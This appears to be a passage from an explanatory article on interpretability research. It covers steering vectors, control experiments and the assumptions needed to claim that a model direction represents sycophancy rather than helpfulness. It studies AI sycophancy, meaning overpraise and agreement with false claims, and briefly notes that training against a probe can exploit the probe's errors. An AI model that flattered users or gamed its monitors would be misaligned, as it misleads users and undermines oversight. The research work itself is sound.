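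At the level of **intervention**, the researcher subtracts the direction while the model answers, and agreement with false claims falls from 40% to 30%. The direction therefore influences agreement on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also produce this behaviour, and the model may not normally use this one.

A **counterfactual** claim is about a single past conversation, such as whether the model would have said 6 if its activation along the direction had been lower. The average effect of steering doesn't show this. A fall from 40% to 30% could mean that steering corrected ten conversations in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected 25 and spoiled 15. Such mixtures are common. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from seven types of prompt. Each type shifted behaviour in the intended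 direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often in the opposite direction.

According to Joshi and colleagues, most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventional evidence, which is not enough because a counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed. Part of this is easy with a language model, since a researcher can rerun the same conversation with the same random numbers for choosing words and change only the activation. This shows the effect of changing the activation. But to find out whether the model would have said 6 if it had been less sycophantic, the researcher must also know what the activation would have been in that case, which depends on having identified the trait correctly.

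### Different vectors with the same effect

Even the interventional level leaves room for rival explanations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Their argument concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. For small changes, adding α times a vector *v* to an activation changes the logits by about

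α × *Jv*,

where the matrix *J* lists how much each logit changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. If later layers ignore some direction *v₀*, then *Jv₀* = 0 and *J*(*v* + *v₀*) = *Jv*. So *v* and *v* + *v₀* have the same effect, and so does *v* plus any multiple of *v₀*.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and later layers read only the first two. Steering with (1, 0, 0) and steering with (1, 0, 5) produce identical outputs, although the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.2. Components that later layers ignore can also make separate traits look entangled. If (1, 0, 0) steers only sycophancy and (0, 1, 0) steers only helpfulness, then (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have the same effects, but their cosine is 0.9.

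The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the activation space has no effect on a real model's outputs. A model has far more logits than activation entries, so every direction may have at least a weak effect. The same direction must also have no effect across all prompts, although *J* changes from prompt to prompt. The argument also covers only outputs, whereas a researcher who can read activations can check whether they differ along *v* or along *v* + *v₀* in ordinary sycophantic answers.

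Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how much of the activation space the output ignores by measuring how activations varied across 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 independent directions. But 200 prompts can't reveal variation along more than 200 directions, so nearly all of the space would have looked unused however the model used it. Pushing an activation along a direction in which it seldom varies may also have a strong effect. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones the output ignores.

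### What the tests on five traits show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they averaged activation differences over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector *v*. They steered each model with *v* alone and with *v* plus a random perpendicular direction, and had classifiers score the replies for the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

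With ten random directions per trait, the average *d* was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With fifty, the ten averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three exceeded 0.2. In a test that included new topics and genres, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the high values to noisier classifiers for these traits. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because *d* is divided by the spread, so more spread should make it smaller.

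Another test compared *v* with the main direction of variation in the same activations. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet *d* stayed below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider the −0.54 pair, for sentiment in Llama, their most striking example of different vectors with equal effects.

However, equal effects are only informative if steering had an effect, because two vectors that do nothing will get the same scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot scores at several strengths including zero, but they report *d* only between steered versions, not for steering with *v* against no steering. A difference of 0.12 between two vectors would be impressively small if that missing value were 1.5, but would show almost nothing if it were 0.15. Two vectors that point partly in opposite directions got similar scores for sentiment, so quite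 possibly neither changed sentiment much.

The logit results differ from the classifier results. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector perpendicular to *v* and of the same length, the logits moved 54–84% as far as steering with *v* moved them in Llama, and 85–105% as far in Qwen, so the addition clearly affected the later layers.

They emphasise instead that adding the perpendicular direction changed the logits less than replacing *v* with a random vector did. The ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But replacing *v* removes one vector and adds another. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, the total change is √2 times as long as either, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the logits responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios are close to this. Llama's are lower, which suggests that its output responded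 more to *v* than to random directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the classifiers may have missed these changes because random pushes alter the wording without consistently raising or lowering a trait. If so, the vectors are equivalent only for the trait measured. They could still differ in their side effects, which matter just as much for separating sycophancy from helpfulness.

### Random directions are not rival traits

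A random direction is also a poor substitute for the direction of a competing trait. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the directions for sycophancy, helpfulness, warmth and other traits, so adding a little of it to *v* barely changes how closely *v* aligns with any of them. To test whether *v* represents sycophancy or helpfulness, a researcher has to compare it with a direction for helpfulness.

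*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. It compares directions that make a model perform a particular task with control directions of equal length. In Llama, the task direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and the four controls had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task direction scored 0.54, lower than three controls that had some structure, which scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The fourth control, a random direction, scored 0.18, so using it alone would have made the effect look specific to the task direction.

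Random controls are still useful for testing whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. One random direction isn't enough, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with the random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested, compared with no steering. Results for the direction under study still differed from the random direction's by 18 to 34 points.

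*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three stricter controls: vectors of the same length as the steering vector, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as steering did. Steering moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. According to the paper, this does not make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour. A direction that mixes sycophancy and helpfulness would pass the same tests, since shuffling the labels removes both.

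### How often papers state their assumptions

If several explanations fit the same result, readers need to know why a researcher chose one of them. Lin and Liu (2026), in another *Position* paper, checked whether interpretability papers give that reason. One of the two authors read ten prominent papers and found no section devoted to identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the results. Six papers discussed such assumptions in part and four not at all. Eight of the ten relied at least partly on a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, instead of stating their assumptions.

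In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the ten full texts are better evidence that such sections are missing. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is in the field.

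Joshi and colleagues studied how papers word their claims. Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method justified, for example when a paper reported a successful probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. This figure depends heavily on how one reads such verbs. The coding scheme counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Language models did most of the coding, and the figure fell to 41.9% when the main model repeated the task under standard conditions. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure measures the risk of misreading and that the papers' findings may be sound.

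Lin and Liu propose that papers say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They recognise that this could become a formality. A useful disclosure would have to name the rival explanation that each assumption excludes.

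### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying AI models have similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. It distinguishes four ways for an estimate to go wrong:

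- The data are noisy or too few.
- Even the best explanation of the kind considered fits badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The measured quantity is not the one in the claim.

The proposed remedy for some of these errors is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*). If seven of 100 random networks do so, it is 8/101, or about 0.08. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to detect whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their scores statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the same layer of randomly weighted versions of BERT. The random layers presumably preserved enough information about the words in the review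 for a probe to work.

The same could happen with sycophancy, because a classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies detected it almost as well as the probes did. Comparing the trained network with random ones would reveal this, but it would not separate sycophancy from helpfulness. If the two labels were correlated, a trained network that represented only helpfulness would also outperform the random ones.

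Several explanations can fit equally well, and more data doesn't solve this problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small trained networks, many different circuits (sets of components) perfectly reproduced the same behaviour, and each circuit allowed several interpretations. New kinds of experiment can help, because each adds a test that may rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations until only one is left.

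### Seven assumptions and their tests

To claim that a direction represents one trait and not another, a researcher needs most of the assumptions in the table.

| Assumption | Test | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The labels measure the intended traits | Check a sample by hand, especially answers with only one trait, and compare the labels with an independent outcome | The direction represents whatever the labellers responded to |
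| Dissociating cases exist | Count the answers with each combination of traits and report the standard errors of a joint fit | The data support only a joint effect |
| No third trait is omitted | Recompute the direction from data in which tone, length or truth varies independently | The direction may belong to the third trait |
| The encoding has the assumed form | Compute the direction separately among helpful and unhelpful answers, and compare linear with nonlinear probes | One direction is not enough, and a failed search doesn't show that the trait is absent |
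| An intervention changes only its target | Measure other traits with room to rise and fall, steer along rival directions, and compare steered activations with ordinary ones | The effect may come from another trait or from an unnatural state |
| Other parts do not compensate | Remove components together as well as singly, and switch one on when the prompt would leave it off | A component with no measured effect may still matter |
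| Results carry over to new prompts and models | Test on left-out topics, other prompt formats and other models | The claim holds only for the conditions tested |

An omitted third trait can change a direction even when the labels stay the same. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports two vectors, each computed from 80 pairs of questions by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. Another property of the questions, which the paper calls basin alignment, matched the labels in one dataset and conflicted with them in the other, and the two vectors pointed in different directions. A researcher with only one dataset would have had no sign that the direction depended on basin alignment.

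The assumption about encoding can fail completely. Suppose activations are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for sycophantic answers and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for others, with all four equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, although a nonlinear classifier could separate the groups perfectly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) identifies this kind of gap between what nonlinear and linear classifiers can read as one reason difference-in-means steering fails.

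Steering and patching can also push activations outside their natural range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of activations that normally stay within a circle of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. They found such shifts with three common methods. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the behaviour the researcher expected. The experiment then seems to confirm an explanation that is wrong for the unmodified model.

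A component can seem unimportant because another compensates when it is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input into two components and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only one component preserves the behaviour, so the behaviour could be explained by the first component, the second, or both. Setting either component alone to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which is possible only if the network uses both. In a large model, researchers may not know which components to switch on.

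How well a direction carries over to new prompts may depend on how consistent the original examples were. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and no prompt type was clearly best. Steering worked better when the activation differences were similar across examples. Researchers can check this before they steer, but very similar examples may also share a trait that the researchers did not account for.

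### Is this direction sycophancy and not helpfulness?

Suppose a researcher has computed a direction from feedback on weak essays and claims that it represents sycophancy, not helpfulness. The first assumption to test is that the labels distinguish the two. Overpraise is fairly easy to label if the raters know how good each essay is. For helpfulness, the researcher can use whether the feedback identifies the main flaw and whether the next draft improves. If both labels come from raters' general impressions, the rest of the experiment cannot support the claim.

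The researcher also needs replies that only flatter, replies that only help, replies that do both and replies that do neither. Flattering replies may be longer or warmer, so length and warmth should vary independently of flattery. Praise for a weak essay is also untrue, which makes truth a possible confound, as it was in the arithmetic experiments. Adding strong essays that deserve the same praise would address this. If the direction responds equally to deserved and undeserved praise, it represents praise in general rather than sycophancy.

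Next, the researcher computes the sycophancy direction separately among helpful and unhelpful replies. If the two directions are similar, a single direction may be adequate. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, sycophancy takes a different form in helpful replies, and steering with the average may work poorly for both kinds of reply.

The steering test has to show that overpraise falls and that helpfulness doesn't change much. A statistically insignificant change in helpfulness isn't enough. Suppose the share of replies that identify the main flaw falls from 60% to 58%, with 750 replies with steering and 750 without. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −7 to +3 points, so a substantial loss remains possible. To exclude any change larger than three points, the researcher needs more than 2,000 replies in each condition, even if the true change is zero.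 Using the same essays in both conditions could reduce this number.

The researcher should then repeat the test with equally long directions for warmth, general agreement and reply length. If subtracting the warmth direction reduces overpraise just as much and has the same side effects, the experiment hasn't distinguished warmth from sycophancy. If subtracting the proposed sycophancy direction has no effect, the researcher can't conclude that the direction is irrelevant, because other components may have compensated.

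A direction that passes all these tests supports a claim such as "in this model, subtracting this direction reduces overpraise of essays and changes flaw detection by less than three points". Extending the claim to business plans, moral dilemmas or another model requires new tests. Results can differ between models, as they did in Gemma and Llama, where the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were similar in one model and different in the other.

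### When a useful intervention is enough

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the intervention works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Such tasks can reveal failures that internal measures miss, and engineers often proceed without a unique explanation.

A developer doesn't need to know exactly what a steering direction represents if their decision would be the same under every remaining explanation. Suppose steering an arithmetic tutor reduces its agreement with false claims from 20% to 8%, while the tutor still accepts 97% of true claims and explains its answers as well as before. If the tests resemble real lessons and the developer keeps monitoring the results, it doesn't matter whether the direction represents sycophancy, low confidence or a mixture,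 or whether the vector contains components that don't affect the output.

Practical tests still need controls and estimates of uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that testing whether a finding is useful can also produce false discoveries. If steering a tutoring model with a random direction reduces its errors just as much as steering with the "sycophancy direction", the improvement isn't specific to that direction.

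The pragmatic case weakens when explanations that fit the test results predict different results elsewhere. For example, a test that uses only false claims can't distinguish a reduction in sycophancy from a reduction in all agreement. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task justifies a broader claim only if the task rules out explanations that predict success there but failure elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when the question was paraphrased, and probes that failed on new kinds of data.

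How precisely concepts must be separated also depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions for a set of related concepts, while editing a specific piece of knowledge requires the individual components. A developer who wants to detect replies that are either sycophantic or unusually warm can use both directions together without separating them. But separating them becomes important if the developer uses a probe to penalise sycophancy during training, because training can exploit the probe's errors, as Shapira and colleagues warned.
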